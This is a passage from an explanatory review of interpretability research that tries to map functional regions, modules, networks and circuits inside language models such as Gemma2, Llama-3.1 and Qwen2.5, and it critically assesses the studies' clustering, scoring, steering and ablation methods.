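Gap is the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data without real groups. Q is the quality of the parcels' written descriptions. R is their redundancy, the extent to which different parcels have descriptions of the same function. The researchers rescaled each measure from 0 for the lowest value among the 30 candidates to 1 for the highest. The combined score peaked at 0.771, for 270 parcels.

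A language model supplied the ratings for Q and confirmed the redundant pairs for R, so 60% of the score depends on a language model's assessment of how well the parcels can be described and told apart. Sun and colleagues say they used these ratings "only to choose a stable descriptive granularity" and do not count them as independent validation of the atlas. This is a fair answer to the objection that the same judgements both shaped and validated the map. But 270 is still partly the number of parcels that was easiest to describe, which may differ from the number of functional units in the model.

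The highest-scoring number is also near the top of the range tested, with only 280, 290 and 300 above it. Those three scored lower, which is some evidence of a real peak, but a search up to 1,000 might have found a higher one. Because of the rescaling, adding larger candidates could also have changed the scores of those already tried.

The other two models give a further reason for caution:

| | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B |
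|---|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | 26 | 3 | 32 |
| SAE features available | 425,984 | 49,152 | 1,048,576 |
| Features in the atlas | 25,968 (6.1%) | 3,374 (6.9%) | 26,759 (2.6%) |
| Best number of parcels | 270 | 270 | 240 |
| Median features per parcel | 82 | 10 | 87.5 |

Sun and colleagues used only three layers and about an eighth as many features for Gemma2-9B-IT as for Gemma2-2B, yet arrived at the same number of parcels. The number probably depends a good deal on the texts and the scoring rule, which were much the same for all three models, because the match would be a surprising coincidence if the number reflected only each model's structure.

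### Naming the parcels

Sun and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to name the parcels. For each parcel, they gave the model a list of keywords, the mix of datasets that activated the parcel, and the 50 examples on which it was most active. The model returned a name of two to four words, a description of 100 to 200 words, and a short account of the parcel's role. Human raters later accepted most of a sample of these descriptions.

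The prompt asked GPT-OSS-20B to act as a neuroscientist and to use terms like those for regions of the human brain, which partly explains names such as "Arithmetic Reasoning Core" and "Privacy & Refusal Engine". The evidence for each name is a list of texts that the parcel responds to, though the name sounds like a description of what the parcel does.

Some parcels have very specific names, such as "German Translation Module", "Door-Access Semantics" and "Bedtime Narrative Processor". Others share a name or have similar ones. The atlas has three parcels called "Fact Retrieval", three called "Factoid Retrieval" and three called "Basic Arithmetic Reasoning", along with a "Fact Retrieval Unit", a "Fact Retrieval Module" and a "Fact-Retrieval Core". These may differ in ways their names don't show, or the clustering may have split one function into several parcels. Two parcels are called "Country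 Identification", so a finding reported under that name alone could refer to either.

The choice of datasets clearly affected the parcels. Some parcels cover birthdays, playgrounds, toys and children's quarrels, which makes sense in a collection that includes thousands of sentences from simple stories, but these are unlikely to be among the 270 main functions of a general language model. Another parcel, named "Unrelated Bias Detector", is described as picking out text unrelated to a bias-classification task. It probably responds to an answer label in one of the test sets.

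### Links between parcels

Sun and colleagues also estimate which parcels feed into which. They call the result a structural connectome, after the maps of connections between brain areas. It makes use of the fact that each SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature becomes active: the more the model's activations point along it, the more active the feature is. The decoder direction is what the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. For a feature f and a feature g in a later layer, the strength of the link is

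s(f → g) = cos(decoder direction of f, encoder direction of g)

If the decoder direction of f is (1, 0) and the encoder direction of g is (0.6, 0.8), the link is 0.6, so activity along f's direction would tend to switch g on. A negative link would tend to keep g off. This assumes the residual stream carries f's contribution forward to g's layer. To get the link from one parcel to another, the researchers average s over all feature pairs in which the first parcel's feature is in the earlier layer.

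Getting directed links this way takes little compute, because it requires only the SAEs' weights and no new runs of the model. But the score doesn't account for what the attention heads and feed-forward blocks between the two layers do. It can also be high simply because the SAEs at both layers have learned the same direction, in which case g is more or less the same feature as f, a few layers later. Averaging can hide strong connections, because two parcels of median size have up to 6,724 pairs of features between them, and a few strong links would hardly change the average. Sun and colleagues use the links mainly as background for interpreting which parcels rise and fall together when the model fails, because those correlations have no direction.

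### Do the parcels hold together?

In one test, Sun and colleagues checked whether each parcel responds to texts of one kind. They took the ten texts that activated each parcel most and compared them using an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. The average similarity was 0.638 within parcels and 0.433 between the texts of different parcels. Texts within a parcel were more alike than texts from different parcels for all 270 parcels, which gave the largest possible test statistic, 36,585. The gap was smaller for Gemma2-9B-IT (0.551 against 0.421) and about the same for Llama-3.1-8B (0.628 against 0.434).

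The result is consistent, but the test is easy to pass. The method grouped features that were active on the same sentences, so the sentences that activate a parcel most strongly would be expected to have something in common. Texts from a single dataset also tend to share a format as well as a topic. A stricter test would check whether the texts that most strongly activate a real parcel are more alike than those for random groups with the same number of features.

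Predicting activity on new texts is harder. For up to 500 examples from each of 40 held-out datasets, the embedding model picked the ten parcels whose descriptions were closest to the text. GPT-OSS-20B then estimated from the descriptions alone how likely each of these parcels was to be strongly active, and Sun and colleagues compared the estimates with the recorded activity. In Gemma2-2B, the descriptions predicted activity better than random clusters, groups of neurons and keyword lists did. In the other two models, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.210 (Gemma2-9B-IT) and 0.270 (Llama-3.1-8B), compared with 0.150 and 0.170 for the best alternatives.

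This is the best evidence that the names are meaningful, because a description that merely sounded plausible would not predict activity on unseen data. But a correlation of 0.270 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in activity, and one of 0.210 for about 4%. A parcel's description therefore helps a little in predicting when it will be active, but those predictions would still be wrong much of the time.

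In the remaining test, which is causal, Sun and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B with one parcel at a time while it answered up to 100 factual questions per parcel. They steered it by adding the decoder directions of all the parcel's features. They counted a success when the new answer was closer in meaning to the parcel's description than the original answer was. Parcels with higher success rates also tended to change the output more.

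The researchers' scoring inflates the success rate. They tried several steering strengths and kept the highest score for each question. If steering had no systematic effect, the answer at any given strength would be as likely to move away from the description as towards it. With four independent results, at least one would then move towards it 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Real results at different strengths are related, so the inflation will be smaller, but it biases every parcel's score upwards. The researchers also left out questions whose answers did not change, which removes some failures.

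Sun and colleagues say they used the best-of-several score only to check whether parcels match their descriptions, and chose the strengths for their later attempts to repair model failures separately. The later experiments therefore avoid this problem, but the single-parcel test is still weak. They also describe no comparison between its results and those from random directions of the same size. At best, the test shows that a parcel's features can pull an answer towards a topic. Their later scores for each parcel's links to capabilities address whether the model relies on those features for a particular ability.

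### Grouping neurons and texts together

In NeuroCogMap, texts affect the parcels only through the researchers' choice of which ones to use. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort neurons and texts simultaneously since, they argue, nobody knows in advance which kinds of text a model treats as belonging together. Their method, ULCMOD, assigns every neuron to a group, whereas NeuroCogMap covers a small share of SAE features. They applied it to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

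Each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts. A good division, by their definition, maximises

L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, and B is a measure of balance. Without B, the method could reach a high ξ with one enormous module and several tiny ones. B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. With ten neurons and ten texts, two modules of five neurons and five texts each have sizes of 25 and 25, so B = 25. If one module has nine of each and the other has one of each, the sizes are 81 and 1, and B falls to about 2.

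There are too many possible divisions to check them all, so Yu and colleagues start from an ordinary clustering and improve it. They hold the texts fixed and move each neuron, one at a time, to whichever module gives the highest L. Then they hold the neurons fixed and do the same with the texts. They repeat both steps until nothing moves. This finds a good division, though not necessarily the best one.

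With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, ULCMOD reached an L of 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best of five standard clustering methods. This is partly because ULCMOD maximises L directly and the others do not. A fairer comparison is how well the modules predict what kind of task a text contains. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average activity of each module in each text. With ten ULCMOD modules, it assigned 77.5% of unseen texts to the right category, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. With 15 modules, the figures were 82.1% and 79.1%. ULCMOD was ahead in every model and at every number of modules, but usually by a few points, so the standard methods find much of the same information.

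Yu and colleagues call the modules decoupled in their title, but their method guarantees some of this separation. It assigns each neuron to exactly one module, which they defend as a simplification that captures the neuron's primary function. This rule fits polysemantic neurons badly. They also show that a module's neurons are active on its own texts and quiet on those of other modules. However, they standardise each neuron to average zero across all texts, so a neuron that is above average on its own module's texts must be below average on the rest taken together.

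As the number of modules rises, broad ones split into narrower ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a division into ten modules included "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing". With 20 modules, programming had split into modules that included "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming", and writing had split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. The broad modules do contain narrower ones that make sense to a human reader, which would be unlikely if the modules were arbitrary. But nearly any collection of objects will split into smaller groups when a researcher asks for more of them, so the splits do not show that creative writing builds on a more general writing ability.

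Yu and colleagues also counted how many of each module's neurons lie in each layer. With five modules, "Information Retrieval" was concentrated in the lower layers, while "Math & Code" extended into deeper ones. They conclude that retrieval requires only the lower layers, but neuron counts alone don't establish this. They would also need to disable the deeper layers' contributions and find that retrieval still worked.

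### Networks borrowed from brain imaging

Sorting each neuron into one box is also unlike how many neuroscientists think of the brain, where a region may take part in several networks. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, allow for this by using independent component analysis (ICA), a technique that researchers often apply to brain scans. It assumes that each measured signal is a mixture of a few hidden sources:

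X = AS

X contains the recorded signals, S the hidden sources, and A how much each source contributes to each signal. In a brain scan, the signals come from small patches of tissue. For language models, Liu and colleagues used the outputs of the feed-forward blocks as the signals. They call these outputs neurons, although they are the numbers a block adds to the residual stream, not its hidden units.

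The algorithm first gives the signals equal variance and removes the simple correlations between them. It then looks for combinations of signals whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve, because a mixture of independent sources tends to look more like a bell curve than the sources themselves do. The algorithm gives every neuron a weight for each source it recovers. For each source, Liu and colleagues discard the neurons with small weights and call the rest a functional network. A neuron with large weights for several sources belongs to several networks.

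To test whether the same networks recur, Liu and colleagues used news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematical problems and computer code. They first analysed 100 texts of each kind together to obtain ten template networks. They then analysed other texts one at a time and counted how many of the resulting networks matched a template. Two networks matched if their overlap, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, was above 0.2. Two networks of 100 neurons therefore match if they share at least 34, even if the other 66 in each are different. Liu and colleagues justify the threshold by their experience that brain networks with an overlap above 0.2 look reasonably similar to the eye.

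GPT-2 produced 2,716 matches in total across all ten templates and all four kinds of text. One template alone matched 208 networks from encyclopedia entries. Qwen2.5-3B produced 648 matches in total, and ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese model with about 6 billion parameters, produced only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to capture them, and that short texts do not supply enough data to extract more. This could be right, and extracting more components from longer texts would test it. Until then, the simpler reading is that stable networks of this kind are common in GPT-2 and have rarely been found in the largest of the three models. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in many other ways.

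The networks that Liu and colleagues display contain a very small share of the neurons, mostly in the deeper layers. They report that masking certain key networks, typically with less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impairs the model, and that a model can match its full performance with less than a tenth of its feed-forward neurons if these come from the right networks. Both results suggest that the networks contain important neurons. But a method that keeps only the largest weights may well select the outlier neurons that Hanna and colleagues warn about, and these alone could account for the damage from masking.

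## How is a parcel linked to a capability?

A parcel can be named "Arithmetic Reasoning" even if the model doesn't need it to get sums right, so researchers have to define the ability and measure how much the parcel contributes to it. Sun and colleagues define each ability by the benchmarks that other researchers use to test it. They then score each parcel against each ability by combining the parcel's activity on those benchmarks, its effect on the answers, and the similarity between two written descriptions.

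### Where the 45 capabilities came from

Sun and colleagues gathered records of papers from major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and kept the 5,683 that mentioned large language models. They extracted the terms these papers used for abilities and the associated benchmarks. They dropped the names of models and implementation details, merged terms with overlapping meanings, and reviewed the pairings of abilities and benchmarks by hand. This left 45 capabilities, which they arranged in four levels, from perception to application.

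Mathematical computation, for example, has three sets of word problems: GSM8K, MAWPS and SVAMP. But at least 19 of the 45 capabilities have only one dataset, and some share that dataset with other capabilities. Few-shot learning, zero-shot learning, contextual learning, prompt learning and knowledge learning all use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Judgment, verification and trustworthiness all use TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Programming and code generation remained separate after the merging, although they have the same benchmark and nearly the same definition.

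The inventory is a fair record of what researchers were testing in those years. It was not designed as a theory of which abilities are distinct, and some entries, such as trustworthiness, are closer to qualities people want in a model than to abilities.

### How the score works

To score parcels for each dataset, Sun and colleagues first average the activity of each parcel's features over the answers, then select the 50 most active parcels for a steering experiment. They may therefore never test a parcel that is rarely active but matters a great deal when it is.

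In the steering experiment, the model reads a question followed by its correct answer, and the researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer. They use the logarithm of the probability, averaged over the tokens. A value of −1.20 corresponds to a probability of about 0.30, and values closer to zero are better. They then repeat the run with the parcel amplified and again with it suppressed, by changing the residual stream h to

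h′ = h + γ × (sum of m × d over the parcel's features)

where d is a feature's decoder direction and m is the highest activity of that feature anywhere in the data. To amplify the parcel they set γ to 0.5, and to suppress it they set γ to −1. This gives two effects, each of which counts only if it goes in the expected direction:

Δ⁺ = max(0, amplified − normal)  Δ⁻ = max(0, normal − suppressed)

The researchers rescale each of the two effects so that the smallest value among the candidate parcels becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. They average the two rescaled effects to get the parcel's intervention score. They give this score and the rescaled activity equal weight, then average the result over the capability's datasets to get R.

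The last ingredient is Q, the similarity between the parcel's description and the capability's definition, as measured by an embedding model. The final score is

M = 0.5 × z(R) + 0.5 × z(Q)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average for all pairs.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a capability has two datasets, and a parcel's rescaled activity on one of them is 0.80. The correct answers in that dataset have an average log probability of −1.20 normally, −1.10 with the parcel amplified, and −1.60 with it suppressed, so Δ⁺ is 0.10 and Δ⁻ is 0.40. If the largest effects among the candidates are 0.20 and 0.50, and the smallest are zero, the rescaled effects are 0.50 and 0.80, which average 0.65. If we leave out a further rescaling, the parcel's score on this dataset is the average of 0.80 and 0.65, or about 0.73. If it scores 0.47 on the other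 dataset, R is 0.60.

Now suppose that Q is 0.55. If R averages 0.30 across all pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15, and Q averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then z(R) is 2 and z(Q) is 1, so M is 1.5. A parcel with an average R of 0.30 and a Q of 0.75 would also score 1.5, because its description would make up for the lack of evidence that it does anything special on the task.

Text similarity has a weight of one half in the final score, activity a quarter, and amplification and suppression an eighth each. But text similarity also depends partly on activity, because GPT-OSS-20B based each description on the texts that activated the parcel most. A parcel that is very active on GSM8K will probably get a description full of arithmetic, which will resemble the definition of mathematical computation, so the same activity raises both the activity and text similarity scores.

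The steering experiment has a different weakness. The activity measure averages over a parcel's features, but the steering vector sums over them. The largest parcel in Gemma2-2B has about 30 times as many features as the smallest, so steering it will usually change the residual stream much more, and a larger change is more likely to disturb any answer. Suppression also subtracts each feature's maximum activity even at positions where the feature was inactive, which can take the residual stream well outside its normal range.

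A negative score in the finished map means only that the parcel's combined evidence is below average. Sun and colleagues interpret negative scores as "comparatively suppressive" relationships, but neither effect can fall below zero, so a parcel whose suppression *improves* the answers gets the same Δ⁻ as one whose suppression makes no difference.

### Do the links pass their tests?

Sun and colleagues found that, in Gemma2-2B, the parcels most strongly linked to a capability were more active on that capability's datasets than unrelated parcels were, with t values from 2.75 to 4.02. A t value is an average difference divided by its standard error, and one above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppressing the linked parcels also lowered the log probability of the right answers more than suppressing unrelated ones did, with t values from 2.75 to 3.92. The results were similar when the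 researchers started from a parcel and compared the capabilities most strongly linked to it with unrelated ones.

The results for the other two models show how large the differences are, which a t value does not. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the parcel with the strongest link lowered the average log probability by 1.08, which cuts the probability of a typical answer token by about two-thirds. Suppressing an unrelated parcel lowered it by 0.17, a cut of about 16%. In Gemma2-9B-IT, the drops were 0.11 and 0.03, or cuts of about 10% and 3%. The comparisons that started from a parcel were less reliable in these models, and four of the 12 were not significant at the usual 5% level.

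These tests partly repeat the procedure that created the links. For the activity tests, Sun and colleagues used held-out examples "where available", which guards against links that reflect quirks of particular questions. They mention no held-out examples for the suppression tests, which use the same steering strength and the same limit of 128 examples per dataset as the scoring. If the examples were also the same, a difference would appear even if all parcels were equally important, because parcels that happened to show larger drops during scoring would get higher scores and then show the same drops in the test. Suppression contributes only about an eighth of the score, so this bias may be modest, but readers cannot distinguish it from a real effect using the published comparison.

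New questions from the same dataset would remove the bias but would not show that a parcel supports the capability in general. To show that, researchers could link parcels to the capability using GSM8K and MAWPS, then test the links on SVAMP, much as Han and colleagues tested their sets of neurons on new tasks. A capability with only one dataset cannot be tested this way. Because of how the steering works, the unrelated parcels should also match the linked ones in size.

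Many of the links are not very specific either. One parcel, "Factual Retrieval Module", is among the five most strongly linked to at least 13 of the 45 capabilities, including attention, multilingual ability and trustworthiness. The parcel may well be important, but we can learn little about any one of these capabilities from that.

### Do benchmarks measure what their labels say?

All of these links assume that a benchmark measures the ability it is labelled with. If a paper uses a benchmark to test logical reasoning, the parcels that affect scores on that benchmark count as logical-reasoning parcels. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Benchmark Profiling*. They defined ten abilities, adapted from a theory of human intelligence, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts who saw a sample of the questions picked the intended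 ability 92.2% of the time, though only 74% of the time for one ability.

For every ability, Kim and colleagues estimated how much each of the model's weights mattered:

importance = |gradient of the loss × weight|

Like attribution patching, this is a straight-line estimate, here of how much the model's error on the ability's questions would change if the weight were zero. They then set the top 1.024% of the feed-forward weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks. From the results they calculated an Ability Impact Score:

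AIS = (normal score − score after ablation) / (normal score − chance score)

An AIS of 0 means that the ablation made no difference, and an AIS of 1 means that it reduced the model's performance to chance. The AIS is negative when the model does better without the weights, so unlike a link in NeuroCogMap, it can also show that weights harm performance.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the benchmarks often depended on abilities that their labels do not suggest. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on the weights for temporal reasoning and common sense, and only modestly on those for deduction. Two benchmarks that researchers often group together as tests of knowledge depended on quite different abilities. CommonsenseQA depended most on inductive reasoning, while Natural Questions Open, which asks factual questions without answer options, depended on a mixture that included temporal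 reasoning and long-term knowledge. MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, depended on nearly all ten abilities.

The most surprising result was on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Zeroing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered the model's score from 77.3% to 74.2%, an AIS of 0.04. Zeroing those for contextual recall, the ability to find details in a passage, lowered it slightly more, to 73.5%. The largest effects came from zeroing the weights for long-term knowledge and those for understanding how the things in a passage relate to one another. This is partly believable, because word problems require careful reading.

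It could also mean that the ablation missed the parts that do the arithmetic. Kim and colleagues left the attention weights alone because, when they zeroed the top 1.024% of all weights, the score on GSM8K fell to about 10% and the model's text became incoherent. Their ablation therefore left out attention heads such as the five that Bair and colleagues found to be necessary for mathematics in the base version of the same model.

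The AIS also exaggerates small losses on benchmarks where the model was already weak. The quantitative-reasoning ablation lowered the score on Natural Questions Open from 17.9% to 13.6%, which gives an AIS of 0.24. The ablation probably did some general damage, which dividing by the low original score magnified. Otherwise, answering factual questions would depend on quantitative reasoning six times as heavily as solving mathematics problems does. Zeroing random weights for comparison and testing each damaged model on the questions for all ten abilities would show how general the damage is.

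Some ablations raised scores. For example, removing the weights for long-term knowledge improved accuracy on LogiQA by one or two percentage points. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the model towards answers that sound plausible but do not follow from the premises. However, the improvement could be chance, because LogiQA's test set has only a few hundred questions and the gain amounts to around ten answers.

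Kim and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a Qwen and a Mistral model and compared the profiles using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.64, which they interpret as broad agreement because it exceeds 0.5. However, unrelated profiles can easily score that high. If two models each drew equally on seven of the ten abilities, chosen at random, they would share 4.9 abilities on average, for a similarity of 0.7. The profiles may therefore reflect the particular model as much as the benchmark.

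### Skills, datasets and modules in one network

Psychologists group some human skills together. Planning and impulse control, for instance, are both executive functions. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, asked whether skills grouped this way also depend on the same parts of a model. They took 53 skills from the cognitive science literature, in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The parts they studied were whole weight matrices, which they call modules. Each layer has seven, including the one that computes attention queries.

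No dataset tests one of these skills alone, so Bhandari and colleagues linked skills to modules indirectly. They gave GPT-3.5 up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and asked it which skills each question required. Separately, they pruned the model for each dataset by removing the weights that mattered least to it. A module counted as important for a dataset if it kept most of its weights, with a reduction if the pruning changed the model's accuracy. They then combined the two sets of links:

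link(skill, module) = sum over datasets of (questions requiring the skill × importance of the module)

In an invented example, if 60 questions in a dataset require planning and a module has an importance of 0.7 for that dataset, the dataset adds 60 × 0.7 = 42 to the link between planning and the module. Bhandari and colleagues used these links to build a network of skills and a matching network of modules. Two skills are strongly connected if they depend on the same modules. They then used a standard algorithm to find communities, which are groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the network.

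The communities of skills did not match the psychologists' categories. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level, agreement stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in three Llama-family models, however heavily the researchers pruned them. The communities of modules still had different mixtures of skills, so the modules were not interchangeable.

Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether these differences were useful. They trained the models further, changing only the modules in the community whose skills best matched each dataset. This altered the weights more than training the same number of randomly chosen modules, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the modules worked best. They conclude that skills are only weakly localised and that the model's knowledge is spread across many modules.

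The experiment is good evidence against the idea that each category of skill has its own set of weight matrices. It is weaker evidence against localisation in general, because a matrix contains millions of weights and could hold separate mechanisms for many skills. The choice of random modules also limits the comparison. The control for each module in a community was a module of the same type one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. Finally, training shows where a model can *learn* a task, which need not be where it already performs it.

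The skill labels are a further source of noise. The list includes echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound) and auditory processing speed, but a written question cannot require either of a language model. If GPT-3.5 assigned such labels haphazardly, the communities of skills would not match the psychologists' categories even in a model with tidy regions.

### What a capability label refers to

A capability in these studies is a set of tasks that people chose, and the model need not contain any unit that corresponds to it. Sun and colleagues accept this, and call their capabilities "task-grounded, distributed functional constructs rather than localized modules". Their map of Gemma2-2B shows how strongly the choice of tasks affects the result. Each of these capabilities has a single dataset:

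| Capability | Dataset | Two of its five top parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | Dialogues about times and durations | Temporal Duration Processing; Temporal Span Calculation |
| Causal reasoning | Questions with yes-or-no answers | Affirmation Detector; Binary Fact-Check |
| Text generation | News articles and summaries | News Fact Extraction; Violence & Death Processing |
| Attention | Questions about books and film scripts | Short-Answer Retrieval; Romantic-Sexual Relational Processing |
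| Self-correction | Mathematics problems | Symbolic Math Manipulation; Algebraic Simplification |

The parcels for temporal reasoning match that capability. The others mostly reflect the subject of the dataset or the form of its answers. For example, a model will often use a parcel for violence when the text is news, but it does not need one to generate text. Self-correction is the clearest mismatch. Sun and colleagues define it as the ability to find and fix one's own errors, but the model's input was mathematics problems with the correct answers supplied, so it had no errors of its own to fix.

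Labels taken from psychology can also mislead because the same task may require different abilities from a person and a model. Sun and colleagues point out that a task that requires a person to memorise something and recall it later may only require a language model to retrieve it from the text it has been given.

Capabilities with different labels can also be scored from the same measurements. Few-shot learning means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and zero-shot learning means doing a task without examples. In Gemma2-2B, both have the same five top parcels as contextual learning, prompt learning and generalization. Four of these five capabilities have MMLU as their only listed dataset, so the activity and steering results behind their scores would be the same even if the model handled each one differently. The shared parcels therefore don't show that the model uses one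 mechanism for all five.

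## Do language and different kinds of reasoning use separate neurons?

People with damage to the brain's language areas can lose much of their ability to speak and understand speech, yet still do arithmetic and work out what other people believe. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for a similar split in language models. Their conclusions differ, largely because they measured different parts of the models and meant different things by "language".

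### Units that respond to sentences

Researchers have looked for parts of models dedicated to language since at least 2023, when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reported a "core linguistic region" among a model's weights. Hanna and colleagues object that researchers in this line of work showed that zeroing the weights harmed the model in many languages, but didn't check whether it harmed other abilities just as much.

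In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They compared the activity of a model's units on 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, ranked the units by the t value of the difference, and called the top 1% the model's language network.

Each of these units is one number in the residual stream at the end of a layer, not a hidden neuron in a feed-forward block. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total, and its language network contains 1,310 of them, about 1%. Because the residual stream is a running total, setting one of its numbers to zero removes everything that earlier layers have added to it. This is a much blunter intervention than removing one neuron's contribution.

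AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the language units in ten models and tested the models on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. The models' average score fell from 73.3% to 44.8%, while zeroing the same number of random units lowered it only to 70.9%. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", but without its language units it mostly repeated the word "fool".

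Hanna and colleagues raised their objection about outlier neurons against this study. Ranking by t value gives some protection, because a unit with large but erratic values gets a low t value. But an outlier whose values are reliably a little larger for sentences would still rank high. The results for Gemma-2B are consistent with this problem. Zeroing just 46 of its language units lowered the average from 69.7% to 45.4%, and zeroing a random 1% of its units lowered it by 9.5 points, far more than in any other model. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 163 units lowered the average by only 1.6 points.

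Some evidence also suggests that this kind of localiser does not simply find outliers. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) used a similar localiser to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. As a control, the researchers took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localiser separately on two batches. If outliers dominated the ranking, the same units should have ranked highest both times. The two sets shared 1.03% of their units, close to the 1.00% expected by chance. This doesn't fully rule out outliers in the language network, since they might respond to the difference between sentences and non-words even if they don't respond to arbitrary labels.

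Even if the units are not outliers, the experiment shows only that models need them for language, not that reasoning can survive without them. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, and so fails every task given in words. Researchers can give someone with aphasia a written sum or a picture puzzle, but a language model can receive a problem only through language.

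### Localisers for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support reasoning. For mathematics, they compared hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15, zeroed the most selective 1% of units, and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or records. They then tested the models on questions about where a character thinks an object is. Some of the scores, in per cent, show how much the results varied:

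| Model | Test | Normal | Selected units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Mathematics | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False beliefs | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | False beliefs | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | False beliefs | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised units for mathematical reasoning in three of ten models and for social reasoning in four. In Qwen2.5-3B, random units mattered far more for reasoning about false beliefs than the units the localiser had chosen.

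Even those counts may be too high. The researchers expected that ablating the mathematics units would lower scores more on harder problems, and they list Phi-3.5-Mini among the models that fit. But its score fell by 14.0 points on the easiest problems and by only 4.6 on the hardest. The model had scored 31.9% on the hardest problems before ablation, and guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall. Several other models were close to guessing on the whole test, so ablation could hardly have shown an effect. The localisers may therefore have missed real specialisation, particularly the social one, which relied on ten pairs of stories.

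### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits, which must be sufficient for a task as well as important to it. They chose five *formal* tasks, which depend on getting the form of language right, and five *functional* tasks, which also require facts or reasoning. The formal tasks included matching a verb to its subject, forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult", and naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower"). The functional tasks included remembering which object is in which box, naming a country's capital, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

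Researchers found a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. If the models had a language region like the one many neuroscientists describe, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional circuits.

Hanna and colleagues used the same measure of overlap as Liu and colleagues, but counted edges. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. They also measured cross-task faithfulness by running the circuit for one task on the examples of another. The medians were:

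| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlaps show almost no sign of a language region. The highest, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are nearly the same task. Three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects had an average overlap of 0.27. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap, the groups mixed formal and functional tasks.

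Functional tasks are also written in words, so their circuits might contain the formal ones. Hanna and colleagues tested this with two tasks that don't involve sentences, symbolic sums and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits, so most of the overlap between functional and formal circuits does not come from reading sentences. Removing the edges that every circuit used, mostly between feed-forward blocks, lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

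The measure can understate how much two circuits share. If one circuit is much larger than another, their overlap is low even when the larger one contains the smaller. The subject–verb circuit has 0.71% of a model's edges and the circuit for the colours of objects has 3.00%, so their overlap could never exceed 0.24. Overlap also counts every edge equally, so it would be low for two circuits that share only ten edges out of a hundred, even if those ten accounted for most of the performance of both.

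Cross-task faithfulness takes importance into account, and on this measure formal tasks did separate from functional ones. The separation was clearer when the researchers rebuilt the circuits from whole components, or from single numbers in the components' outputs. But the circuits were not good at each other's tasks. With a median of 0.11, a formal circuit typically recovered about a tenth of the full model's performance on another formal task, compared with the 85% it had to recover on its own. This suggests that formal tasks share some important machinery, but not enough for one circuit to handle them all.

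### Grammar has divisions of its own

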